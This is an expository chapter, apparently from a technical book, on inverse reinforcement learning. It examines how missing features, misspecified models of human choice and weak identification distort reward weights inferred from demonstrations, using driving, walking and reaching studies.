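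Their robot therefore estimates a second quantity, β, along with the weights θ. It assumes that the probability of a human input is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost depends on θ, so β is the inverse of the noise level. The costs need a fixed scale, because the robot cannot distinguish scale from noise using choices alone. If no θ makes the push look sensible, the estimated β is low for every θ, and the robot can treat the input with caution. Bobu and colleagues applied the method to a seven-jointed arm, using both demonstrations and physical corrections.

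They acknowledge that a robot can sometimes explain an input fairly well with the wrong features and mistake the omission for slight noise. This happens more often when the robot has a richer set of hypotheses, and only much more human input can expose the omission. On the busy motorway, even unlimited input of the same kind would not expose it, because β would be as high as with a complete list of features. A low β gives the researcher a reason to look for a missing feature, although a clumsy person can also produce one. A high β is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

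### When the learner sees fewer features than the teacher

Someone who only wants a machine to behave well may not care that a weight includes part of another feature's effect. If the feature list is complete, matching the demonstrator's feature counts is enough to achieve that aim. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) worked out how much of this guarantee still holds when the list is incomplete.

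In their model, the teacher's reward is w·f, with w scaled to length 1, and the learner sees only Af, where A is a matrix. In the simplest case, A deletes some of the features. They define the teaching risk ρ as the largest value of w·v over all vectors v of length at most 1 that A maps to zero. If A only deletes features, ρ is the length of the deleted part of w. For the driver with weight vector (3, −1, −2), which has length √14, deleting closeness gives a risk of 2/√14 ≈ 0.53. Deleting discomfort would give 0.27, and deleting speed would give 0.80. All three figures would change if the researcher measured the features in other units.

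If the learner matches the teacher's feature counts to within ε, as far as it can see them, the difference between their true long-run rewards is less than

ε/σ(A) + ρ · diam

Here diam is the greatest distance between the feature counts of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction perpendicular to those it erases. If A only deletes features, σ(A) = 1. A loss of ρ · diam is possible even when the visible features are imitated perfectly.

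Haug and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The teacher's best policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells. A learner could match everything it sees in that demonstration by going left and alternating between the two worst cells. In the worst case, the teacher does better by demonstrating a worse policy, which alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right. The only other simple policy that looks the same to the learner alternates between the middle cell and the one to its left, which loses much less reward. Optimal demonstrations are therefore not always the safest when the learner lacks features.

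The bound is often pessimistic. On the busy motorway, a learner that matches speed and discomfort automatically matches closeness, so it loses nothing despite a risk of 0.53. In their experiments on a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features, learners with randomly chosen blind spots often did well even when the risk was fairly high, and the learners' results varied less as the risk fell. Learners also did better when the discount factor was high, because eventually finding any good region was then nearly as good as finding the nearest one quickly.

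Haug and colleagues also prove that if the risk is above zero and the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary, the teacher's optimal policy looks suboptimal to the learner under every reward the learner can express. This would explain why a flawless demonstrator can appear noisy. With finitely many states and actions, however, the set has flat faces and corners, and an optimal policy at a corner can still look optimal to a learner with missing features.

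### Options that the person never considered

Even with a complete list of features, a researcher can have the wrong model of how the person chooses. One common error is to be wrong about which options the person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it infers that they prefer flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

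The same mistake can reverse the signs of both inferred weights. Suppose a driver with weights of 3 on speed and −1 on discomfort can keep lane, take a rough overtake (speed gain 1, discomfort 2) or take a smooth one (speed gain 1, discomfort 1), but notices the gap for the smooth one only one time in ten. Overall, the driver keeps lane 25.1% of the time, takes the rough overtake 68.2% of the time and the smooth one 6.7%.

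A researcher who assumes the driver always sees all three options gets log-odds of 1 for the rough overtake and −1.33 for the smooth one. The equations w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = −1.33 have a single solution, about (−3.7, 2.3), which fits the data perfectly but describes a driver who hates speed and enjoys discomfort.

Freedman and colleagues tested how much such errors matter in four 20-by-20 grids containing a goal and lava. They compared a robot given the correct set of routes that the simulated person had considered with one given an incorrect set. The median loss was zero in each class of error they tried, so the robot usually learned an equally good policy. The losses were by far the worst when the two sets each contained routes that the other lacked and the best route was only in the robot's set. In a fifth grid, the person considered only routes that end at the goal. The robot's set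 also included a route that avoided the lava altogether, so the robot treated that route as one the person had rejected and learned a very inaccurate reward.

They also prove that the expected loss is zero under certain symmetry conditions. The person must make the same choice from their own set of options as from the robot's, and swapping the two sets must produce an equally likely case. Each harmful error is then offset by an equally likely helpful one. Human inattention probably doesn't meet these conditions. Researchers tend to list every physically available option, so their errors are mostly in the same direction, and the driver above would have chosen differently if they had noticed the smooth gap.

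### Small errors in the model of choice

A researcher can also mistake impatience for a difference in preferences. Driver A, who dislikes overtaking the lorry (−1) but gains 0.2 from each step on the open road, has so far had a discount factor of 0.9. If it is instead 0.8, the open road is worth 0.8 × 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 0.8 at the moment of decision, and the driver overtakes 45% of the time. A researcher who knows the −1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would infer a weight of 0.09 on open road, less than half the true figure.

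No model of human choice is exactly right, so researchers need to know whether a nearly right one gives nearly right reward weights. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measuring the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the person's actual choice probabilities and the model's.

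When actions are continuous, a very small error in the model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any data set and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues construct a person who would plausibly have produced those data and whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's in every state and for every reward. The squared error in the inferred parameters still exceeds half of the largest squared distance between any two candidates. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data set. In one example, people with a particular kind of reward are a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval around the single observed action. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider this unlikely in practice.

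The encouraging answer is a bound. If the logarithms of the choice probabilities, as functions of the parameters, curve downwards at a rate of at least c, then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

and improving the model of the person tightens the bound in proportion. They show that some simple navigation problems violate the condition. It is also demanding for a reward with several weights, because Hong and colleagues require the curvature in every state separately. A choice between two options supplies one equation, so with two weights there is always a change that leaves its log-odds the same, and c would have to be zero. They also assume that the true parameters are identifiable, which rules out null directions from the start.

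Further bounds relate the divergence to particular biases, but they can be very loose. With three actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.9 for the model and 0.8 for the person, the bound allows a divergence as high as 30. At that level, the model could give the person's typical choices probabilities about ten trillion times too low.

Hong and colleagues tested reward inference on simulated people whose behaviour differed from the assumed model. On three small grids, these people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, they misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. In all these tests, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the model diverged from the person's behaviour. The researchers then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a single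 policy to imitate them. These players failed to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers moved their model step by step from near-optimal play towards the human policy, the inferred reward steadily improved.

This is good evidence that moderate biases need not be catastrophic, but it comes from easy cases. Each experiment had only one unknown parameter, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so one feature's weight could not be wrongly assigned to another. The model of the human players also improved by moving straight towards the right answer, which researchers can't ensure when they don't know that answer.

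Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach much more pessimistic conclusions by allowing every possible reward. They call a model robust to an error if the inferred reward is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly despite that error. A model that assumes an optimal demonstrator is not robust to any error, while one that assumes a softmax demonstrator is robust only to a wrong noise level, including one that varies with the reward.

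A weaker requirement is that the inferred reward have the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate consider a variant of the softmax model in which the demonstrator evaluates each action as if all later actions would be optimal. Inference with this variant meets the requirement for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often, such as the driver who takes the best option 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. But this result requires a reward flexible enough to reproduce all of that person's choice probabilities, and a reward built from a short list of features often isn't.

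They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank policies the same way, to 1, where the rewards are opposites. The measure ignores shaping terms and changes of scale. They prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next.

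The lorry example shows how this can happen. Suppose a driver gets 900.8 for overtaking and −100 for every step on the open road. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted open-road rewards sum to −900, so overtaking is worth 900.8 − 900 = 0.8. With 0.901, they sum to −910.1, and overtaking is worth −9.3. If the driver's discount factor is 0.901 and the researcher assumes 0.9, the researcher sees a driver who almost never overtakes and infers a reward under which overtaking is bad. Yet under the driver's true reward, overtaking is good at the assumed discount factor of 0.9.

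This reward is strange because it consists almost entirely of a huge shaping term. Skalse and Abate find that ruling out such rewards sometimes helps. Their main argument about wrong transition probabilities no longer applies if the reward can depend only on the state and action, not the next state. Ruling out rewards that differ from each other by a shaping term also removes their argument about discount factors. A short list of features without null directions imposes this second kind of restriction. They add that the true reward must also satisfy the restriction, which a missing feature would prevent.

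They also show that a small error in the observed choice probabilities can reverse the inferred reward, because a very weak preference and its opposite both produce nearly random behaviour. Requiring rewards to have a fixed size doesn't solve this, since a large shaping term can supply the required size while the real preference stays tiny. This can't happen if the features have no null direction and there are limits on how small and how large the weights can be.

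Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique answer and for measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two rewards can be close by that measure and still lead to opposite policies. Both criticisms are fair for unrestricted rewards. The two papers are easier to reconcile when the reward is built from a few hand-picked features. In that case, small modelling errors tend to cause moderate errors in the weights if the features are well separated and the list is complete, but they become dangerous when some combination of features comes close to a shaping term.

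### Separating preferences from irrationality

One response to these problems is to use the same data to learn both people's preferences and how they choose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that this cannot succeed without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases, and the researcher observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

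Armstrong and Mindermann start from the premise that every possible reward fits the person's behaviour. For any reward R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces the observed policy π. Observing the person in more settings does not help, because the planner can include a response to each of them. A researcher can reject such a planner as implausible and assume a softmax planner instead. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that an assumption of this sort is needed, and they call it normative because it concerns what counts as acting well or badly by one's own standards, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

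Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does little to rule out absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that for some absurd pairs this program is almost as short as for any pair that fits the behavior. One such pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always produces π. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Their argument is that a program describing any pair that fits can generate π by applying the planner p to the reward R, and a few extra lines of code then turn π into either of the absurd pairs.

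These extra lines are short only in a reasonable programming language, as they acknowledge. One could invent a language in which the correct pair has a one-character name, but only by already knowing which pair is correct. A person's real goals may also offer the best way to compress their behaviour, but simplicity still wouldn't identify the correct pair, because the program for an absurd pair can contain the compressed version and use it to compute π.

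Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. A softmax driver with weights of 3 on speed and −1 on discomfort makes the same one-off choices as a driver with weights of −3 and 1 who is more likely to choose an option the lower its reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. A researcher can reasonably assume that people do fairly well by their own standards, which rules out the reversed driver. This assumption doesn't rule out the two absurd pairs, because the person's behaviour is perfect under both.

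The last premise is that a sensible account of a person is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture, and their evidence for it is informal. They point out that an account of someone's biases would need a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person. An opponent could argue that many biases are sensible ways of using limited mental effort, which would make the true planner simpler than it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could work this out in practice, and object that the argument treats human goals as if they were evolution's.

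The main conclusion holds even if this conjecture is false. The sensible account would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, so we could still not use simplicity to choose between them. The conjecture is needed only for the stronger claim that the absurd accounts are simpler.

Researchers must therefore assume something about how people choose, though the argument doesn't establish how much. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions. Using data to learn what isn't assumed has proved hard so far. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and, as Hong and colleagues report, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. A list of features doesn't remove the need for assumptions about how people choose, because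 it restricts the reward but not the planner.

### Too few features or too many

A researcher can at least try to fix missing features by adding to the list. Suppose the researcher studying the busy motorway adds closeness. Since closeness always equals half the discomfort there, the three features give only two independent equations, and (0, 1, −2) is a null direction. The true weights (3, −1, −2) now fit, but so do (3, −2, 0) and (3, 0, −4).

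The longer feature list gives a range of answers that includes the right one, whereas the shorter list gave a single wrong answer. If the researcher assumes that the driver enjoys neither discomfort nor closeness, the discomfort weight can be anything from −2 to 0. The predicted chance that the driver will overtake when the speed gain is 1, the discomfort is 2 and no cars are near then ranges from 27% to 95%. This range shows the uncertainty that a single forecast of 27% leaves out, but it is much less useful.

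Features that are nearly redundant cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the part of closeness that varies independently of speed and discomfort has a standard deviation of 1. Estimating its weight with a standard error of 0.2 then takes at least 100 choices between two options. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, it takes at least 10,000. With less data, the estimates for discomfort and closeness can have large errors in opposite directions while their combined effect stays accurate. A longer list of features also makes omissions harder to notice, because the extra features can account for more of the effect of those still missing.

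The right length for the list therefore depends on how the recorded situations vary. Data from the busy motorway alone cannot determine the weight on closeness, whatever other features the list includes. Adding a record of the same driver on an empty road would make this possible. If the driver accepts the overtake 73% of the time there, then 3 + 2w₂ = 1, so the discomfort weight is −1, and the motorway data then give a weight of −2 for closeness.

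## Weights recovered from human movement and driving

Even when the table D passes the rank test, meaning it has full rank and only one set of weights fits, estimating those weights can take more choices than anyone will ever record. Statisticians call this problem weak identification, and it often arises when researchers fit weights to how people walk, reach and drive.

### A rank condition that barely holds

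Suppose the motorway driver faces only two kinds of choice, both between overtaking and keeping lane. Overtaking has a speed gain of 1 in both, but a discomfort of 2 in the first and 2.1 in the second. The rows (1, 2) and (1, 2.1) are not proportional, so the rank is 2 and the weights are identifiable.

The information matrix measures how quickly data narrow down the weights. One choice between two options contributes p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where x is the difference in features and p is the chance of taking the first option. After many choices, the covariance of the maximum likelihood estimates is roughly the inverse of the sum of these contributions. If the two kinds of choice are equally common and p(1 − p) is the same for both, the sum is proportional to

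M = (1, 2)(1, 2)ᵀ + (1, 2.1)(1, 2.1)ᵀ

which has the rows (2, 4.1) and (4.1, 8.41). Its eigenvalues are about 10.41 and 0.00096. The standard error in the direction of each eigenvector is proportional to one over the square root of its eigenvalue, so the error in the worst direction is √(10.41/0.00096) ≈ 104 times the error in the best. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of choices, learning the worst direction as precisely as the best would take about 10,800 times as much data.

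The best-identified direction is close to (1, 2.05), which corresponds to the overall appeal of a typical overtake. The worst-identified direction is close to (2.05, −1), along which a higher weight on speed is offset by a stronger dislike of discomfort. This is almost the same as (2, −1), which would be the null direction if the data contained only the first kind of choice.

If the driver's weights are 3 and −1, then p(1 − p) is about 0.2 for both overtakes. After 10,000 choices, the standard error is about 0.01 in the best-determined direction and 1.0 in the worst. Moving two standard errors either way along the worst direction gives weights of about (4.8, −1.9) or (1.2, −0.1). Both pairs predict the recorded choices to within one percentage point. Their predictions differ more for a smoother overtake with a speed gain of 1 and a discomfort of 1. The driver would accept this overtake 88%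 of the time, but the first pair predicts 95% and the second 74%.

Adding a third kind of choice helps much more than adding choices of the same two kinds, which helps very slowly. If the smoother overtake were as common and as informative as the other two kinds, the ratio between the worst and best errors would fall from 104 to about 8.

### Simulated walkers and arms

The cleanest test of a method is to simulate a body with weights the researcher has set, then try to recover them. Studies of movement usually use costs rather than rewards, so the body minimises a weighted sum of features, and a larger weight penalises its feature more heavily.

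Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2021), in *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, did this for a two-dimensional, two-legged walker with a torso, two thighs and two shanks. The true cost had three features: squared hip torque, squared knee torque, and how fast the torques changed. They tried one set of equal weights and three sets that each penalised one feature more heavily. The weights clearly affected the gait. Penalising hip torque more heavily cut the hip feature from 0.098 to 0.036 and raised the knee feature from 0.081 to 0.204.

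The method takes one simulated step as input and looks for weights under which that step is better than every alternative on a list. It then computes the best step for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats, up to 25 times. At the end it returns the weights whose predicted step came closest to the observed one. With a perfect model and a perfect recording, the average error in the weights was below 1%.

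In separate tests, Rebula and colleagues then added 5% noise to the recording, made the model's legs 10% heavier, and assumed that the walker was going 10% faster than it was. In another test, they added three "distractor" costs that had played no part in producing the step: torso angle, deviation from a set step length, and the height of the swinging foot. The distractors caused the largest errors in the weights, yet the predicted step stayed about ten times closer to the observed one than in the other tests. Noise caused the smallest weight error of these tests but the worst match to the movement of any condition.

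In this experiment, the quality of the fit was a poor guide to the accuracy of the weights. This problem arose almost entirely in the case with equal true weights, where a combination of distractors could substitute for the real costs. The search found nearly correct weights but dropped them because another set, with a lot of weight on distractors, matched the step slightly better.

Rebula and colleagues suggest that those weights are "roughly as valid" as the true ones. That is fair for reproducing this one step, but a doctor could not rely on those weights to tell whether a patient is protecting a knee.

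They also warn that if something in the task forces a person to walk a certain way and the model leaves out that constraint, the fitted weights will make this way of walking look like a preference.

Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, found a similar mismatch in a simulated arm with two joints, again with known weights. The arm reached for a point in 1.2 seconds, and the five candidate costs were joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and the rate of change of torque. The researchers added noise to each joint at 11 levels, from 0.1 to 10 degrees.

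Bečanović and colleagues aimed partly to replace a popular shortcut that checks how nearly a recorded movement satisfies the mathematical conditions for being optimal, without computing the movement that the weights predict. The shortcut is fast, but they report that even very small amounts of noise can change its answer completely. Fitting the predicted movement to the recorded one is more robust but slower. Their reformulation solves for the weights and the movement together, which cut the average time from 8.2 seconds to 0.55.

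The error in the recovered movement grew steadily with the noise, and at most noise levels the weights were recovered accurately. At some levels, though, the weights were wrong even though the movement matched. The researchers attribute this to correlated costs, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. With such costs, changing the weights barely changes the best movement, and the fit can use that small change to match noise. They describe this as overfitting and propose training on more than one movement. Repeating the same reach would only average out the noise, as with the two overtakes, but a reach to a different target could separate the costs.

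### Measuring how nearly a movement fixes its weights

*Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) presents a test for such problems that doesn't require the true weights and works on any stretch of a movement.

If a movement is optimal, no tiny change to it can lower the total cost. This gives equations that are linear in the r weights. When the recording stops early, the equations also contain n further unknowns, one for each variable in the state, which stand for the effects on what happens after the recording ends. Jin and colleagues collect the coefficients in what they call the recovery matrix H, so that

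H · (weights, further unknowns) = 0

If the listed features can explain the movement, the rank is at most r + n − 1, because any multiple of a solution is also a solution. If the rank reaches r + n − 1, the weights are unique up to scale. If two different combinations of the features both explain the movement, the rank stays below r + n − 1 however long the recording is. If the rank reaches r + n, only zero solves the equations, so no weighting of the listed features makes the movement optimal.

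A matrix built from noisy data almost always technically has full rank. Jin and colleagues therefore use its singular values, which are close to zero for directions that the matrix maps almost to zero. They divide the second smallest singular value by the smallest and accept the weights once the ratio reaches 100. A high ratio means that one solution nearly satisfies the equations and no other comes close.

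The researchers tested this on a simulated arm with true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the squared torques at its two joints. The movement lasted one second and had 2,000 time steps. Based on the number of equations and unknowns, three steps could be enough, but the method needed an average of 101 at a moderate noise level and 289 when the noise was ten times larger. Adding four irrelevant features (the third and fourth powers of the torques) raised the theoretical minimum only from three steps to five, but it raised the average number needed from 101 to 414. This is another example of weak identification, since a few steps gave enough equations but not enough usable ones.

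After the longer recording, the relative error in the weights was still only 0.3% with all six features. Jin and colleagues conclude that irrelevant features do not influence recovery, but their figures suggest a weaker claim, that irrelevant features can do little harm if the researcher has four times as much informative recording.

When recording starts also matters. In another simulation, a system settled within about ten steps and then hardly moved. Given only later stretches of the motion, older methods that did not account for what happened after the recording converged on a weight of −0.382 for a feature whose true weight was 0.845. The recovery matrix method found the correct weights from every starting point tested, usually within 20 steps.

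The test is harder to interpret when the demonstrations come from people. A low ratio can arise because two solutions nearly work, which calls for more varied movements, or because none does, which calls for a better list of features. To tell these cases apart, a researcher should look at the two singular values as well as their ratio.

In *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) test whether any weights could work. They measure how far the observed movement lies from the nearest movement that is optimal for some mixture of the listed costs. If the distance is large, the list is wrong, whatever the weights. The exact distance is hard to find in general, so they bound it. A local search gives an upper bound, and a relaxed version of the problem, which a computer can solve reliably, gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is bigger than the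 error the researcher can tolerate, the researcher can reject the list.

The tests are toy examples with no true weights to recover. In one, each "movement" is a point in a plane and the list has five quadratic costs. For 100 noisy points outside the set, the true distance averaged 4.09, which the search matched. The lower bound was 3.78, and the popular shortcut picked costs whose best points were 6.98 away. The shortcut can therefore make a list of costs look worse than it is.

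A small distance doesn't determine the weights, however. Five weights that add up to one have four free values, and a point in a plane has only two coordinates, so even a perfect match would usually leave many possible sets of weights. The distance shows whether the listed features can describe the movement. A researcher needs something like the recovery matrix to find out whether only one set of weights fits it.

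### Reaching for a bar

Nobody knows the true weights for real people, so the evidence has to be indirect. In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) used recordings that Bastien Berret and colleagues had published in 2011. Seated volunteers pointed at a vertical bar 20 times from each of five starting postures, moving only the shoulder and elbow. Mehrdad and colleagues used data from two of the twenty volunteers. They fitted weights for seven costs, including energy, joint acceleration, joint torque and hand velocity, to ten trials per posture from one person. They then tested the fit on that person's other ten trials per posture and on all of the second person's trials.

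They suspected that people's priorities change during a reach, for example from speed at first to accuracy near the end. So they also cut each movement into six or eight equal sections and gave each section its own weights. The errors below are in degrees of joint angle, averaged over the five postures:

| Sections | Weights per posture | Training trials | Same person, new trials | Second person |
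|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 42 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 56 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

Errors varied a lot around these averages. With eight sections, the error on new trials was 2.8 degrees for the fourth posture and 13.6 degrees for the third.

Mehrdad and colleagues read the improvement as support for changing priorities. They may be right, but using six times as many weights would improve the fit for many other reasons. For example, the extra weights could compensate for a missing cost that matters more at some moments than at others. The predictions carried over to the second person, which is evidence against gross overfitting, though going from six sections to eight made them slightly worse. The researchers acknowledge that one extra person is a small test.

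Joint acceleration received the most weight in the fit, especially at the start and end of the movement. This agrees with many earlier studies of smooth reaching, but not with Berret and colleagues, who had found that energy played a substantial part in the same collection of recordings. Mehrdad and colleagues found that energy contributed only marginally, and in only three of the five postures. They suggest that the discrepancy may be due to differences in how the two groups normalised the weights.

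The two analyses also differ in the fitting method, the number of volunteers and whether the weights may change over time, so it is hard to tell why they disagree. But the comparison is more informative than another table of small errors. It shows that people can study the same reaches and disagree about whether the volunteers were saving energy, so the data and the seven costs are not enough to settle the question.

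### What a driving model has to get right

Studies of driving have the advantage of large public recordings. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) used the NGSIM data in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To collect these data, researchers tracked nearly 3,000 vehicles along 640 metres of US Highway 101 for 15 minutes one morning.

Huang and colleagues chose eight features. One is speed, and three concern comfort: forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and forward jerk. Two measure risk and rise as the time gap to the car in front or behind gets shorter. The seventh records whether there is a collision, and the last adds up the braking that the driver forces on other cars. They fixed the collision weight at −10, because this gave better predictions than learning it, and fitted the other seven.

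The model assumes that a driver plans five seconds ahead, considers about 30 possible paths and picks one with the softmax formula. Each path ends at a speed within 5 metres per second of the current speed and either stays in lane or moves left or right. The researchers simulated the traffic to predict the outcome of each path. Other cars followed their recorded paths but slowed down according to a standard car-following rule if the driver got in the way.

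The researchers' main measure of success is "human likeness", the distance between the real driver's position after five seconds and the nearest endpoint of the model's three most probable paths. Despite the name, a lower number is better. For 100 drivers, fitting separate weights to each person gave an average of 2.07 metres on test scenes, and one set of weights for everyone gave 2.68. A conventional pair of rules for following and changing lanes gave 4.50, and assuming constant velocity gave 4.99.

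The ranking is probably right, but the gap between the fitted models and the conventional methods is partly an artefact. Each conventional method produces a single path, so it gets one attempt, while the fitted models get three. The measure also depends only on where the car ends up. A driver who brakes hard and then speeds up can finish in the same place as one who cruises, although they weigh comfort quite differently.

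The test scenes also overlapped heavily with the training scenes. Each driver took 50 to 70 seconds to cover the stretch of road, and Huang and colleagues cut this into 50 five-second scenes. Fifty scenes would fill 250 seconds if they didn't overlap, so neighbouring scenes must share about four of their five seconds. The researchers randomly chose 35 scenes for training and kept 15 for testing. Most test scenes therefore contain driving that also appears in training scenes that start slightly earlier or later.

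A minute of driving is little data for learning seven weights, and half of the 100 drivers never changed lane. Paths that change lane involve more sideways acceleration than those that stay, so for these drivers a more negative weight on sideways acceleration almost always improves the fit, however negative it already is. The weight is limited only by a penalty on large weights that the researchers added to prevent overfitting. The data therefore show that these drivers dislike whatever lane changes involve, but the penalty largely determines how strong that dislike appears.

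### Adding courtesy

The most interesting feature on the list is the braking forced on others. To see what it contributed, Huang and colleagues refitted the models without it. They also tried keeping the feature but letting the other cars in the simulation follow their recorded paths regardless of what the driver did. The test errors in metres were:

| Weights | Full model | No courtesy feature | Other cars don't react |
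|---|---|---|---|
| One set per driver | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.15 |
| One set for everyone | 2.68 | 3.41 | 3.17 |

Dropping the feature increased the errors by 6% with individual weights and by 27% with shared ones. This may be because seven weights fitted to one minute of one person's driving can compensate for most of a missing feature's effect, as the discomfort weight did for closeness in the earlier example. Shared weights have to fit drivers in many situations, where such compensation fails more often.

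The last column shows that the models without reactions fitted the training scenes slightly better than the full versions but predicted the test scenes worse. The behavior of the simulated traffic is an assumption, and a wrong assumption changes which paths look risky and therefore which weights fit.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, also found that a courtesy term brought predictions significantly closer to the paths of real NGSIM drivers. They define the term differently, as how much worse off the car's behavior leaves another driver than some alternative would, and it is zero if the other driver is no worse off. A weight λ sets how much this term counts relative to the car's own cost function. In simulated lane changes, a car with a higher λ left a larger gap, and the driver behind braked less.

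The meaning of a weight on "courtesy" depends on the alternative to which the car's behaviour is compared. Sun and colleagues consider three alternatives: the car was never there, the car was there only to help the person, or the car kept doing what it was doing. They simulate a person turning right while a self-driving car comes straight on from the left. Under the first or second alternative, a courteous car slows down and lets the person go first. Under the third, the courteous car carries on, because the person would have had to wait anyway. Two researchers could therefore report the same weight on courtesy for cars that behave in opposite ways at this junction.

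Both studies give good evidence that predictions improve when the model includes a driver's effect on others, but this does not establish that drivers care about others. Forcing the car behind to brake is unpleasant for its driver, but it also raises one's own chance of being hit, so drivers may avoid it for their own safety. Huang and colleagues partly account for this with a separate feature for the gap behind. However, a gap in seconds measures that danger only roughly, and the courtesy feature could reflect the part it misses.

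### Units and normalisation

The size of a weight depends on the units of its feature. A weight on speed of 3 per metre per second represents the same preference as 0.83 per kilometre per hour. Researchers therefore usually put the features on a common scale before comparing weights, as Morales and Ferreri did with their side-by-side vehicles.

Huang and colleagues divide each path's total for a feature by the largest total in their data, so every feature runs from 0 to 1. This removes the units but makes the weights depend on the most extreme path recorded or simulated. Suppose drivers in two data sets have the same weight on forced braking, −0.1 per unit. If the largest totals are 20 and 40, the normalised weights are −2 and −4, which would wrongly suggest that the second group is twice as considerate.

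The same problem affects comparisons between features. Huang and colleagues highlight each driver's three largest weights, excluding the collision weight, as the most important. But a normalised weight gives the effect of going from zero to the most extreme value in the data, and most decisions involve much smaller differences. A weight of −4 on a feature that typically varies by 0.02 between the available paths changes a path's reward by 0.08, while a weight of 1 on a feature that varies by 0.5 changes it by 0.5. Multiplying each weight by the typical difference between options gives a better idea of what influences the choices, although the result depends on the traffic as well as the driver.

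Normalising the features changes the fitted reward when the fit penalises large weights, as Huang and colleagues' does, because the penalty falls hardest on features with small numerical values. If the fit depended only on the data, normalising would just rescale the weights. The measure of weak identification also depends on units. In the example with two overtakes, measuring discomfort in units twice as large lowers the ratio of the worst error to the best from 104 to 82, but the uncertainty about any particular choice stays the same. Rebula and colleagues gave their walker "equal" weights after multiplying the rate of change of torque by 0.001 to make it comparable in size to the other costs.

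I trust a claim about weights more when it is stated as a trade-off, such as how many extra seconds a driver will accept to avoid one hard brake.

### Good predictions on familiar roads

On new choices of the two familiar kinds, the driver's weights (3, −1) and the rival account's weights (4.8, −1.9) differ by about 0.0002 in average log-likelihood per choice. Dropping the courtesy feature changed Huang and colleagues' training log-likelihood by 0.06 to 0.08 per path, hundreds of times as much. A held-out test on similar roads can therefore expose a badly chosen feature list yet have almost no power to distinguish two sets of weights that differ along a weak direction. Holding out data guards against fitting noise but doesn't add the kind of choice that would distinguish them.

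Huang and colleagues came closer to testing a change of conditions in one experiment. They kept the learned weights but replaced the recorded movements of the surrounding cars with forecasts, which a self-driving car would have to use. The error rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres with individual weights, but only from 2.68 to 2.72 metres with shared ones. They attribute the rise to errors in the forecasts, which distort the risk features. Individual weights still gave better predictions, but part of their advantage depended on accurate information about the other cars.

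Later work has mostly focused on the forecasts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, moved from the highway to city streets and trained a neural network to predict how other road users would respond to each path the car might take. Their planner then ranks the paths by a weighted sum of speed, comfort, headway, sideways distance and collision probability. It came closer to human driving than the methods they compared it with. Their main measure of human likeness is again the distance from the path a person drove, so it has the same limitation.

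The largest and most practical success in this area is in choosing routes. In 2023, Matt Barnes and colleagues at Google described a version of inverse reinforcement learning for Google Maps that handles hundreds of millions of states and recorded trips. They reported that its routes matched the ones people took 16% to 24% better. Even that many trips can't determine the weights along an exact null direction.

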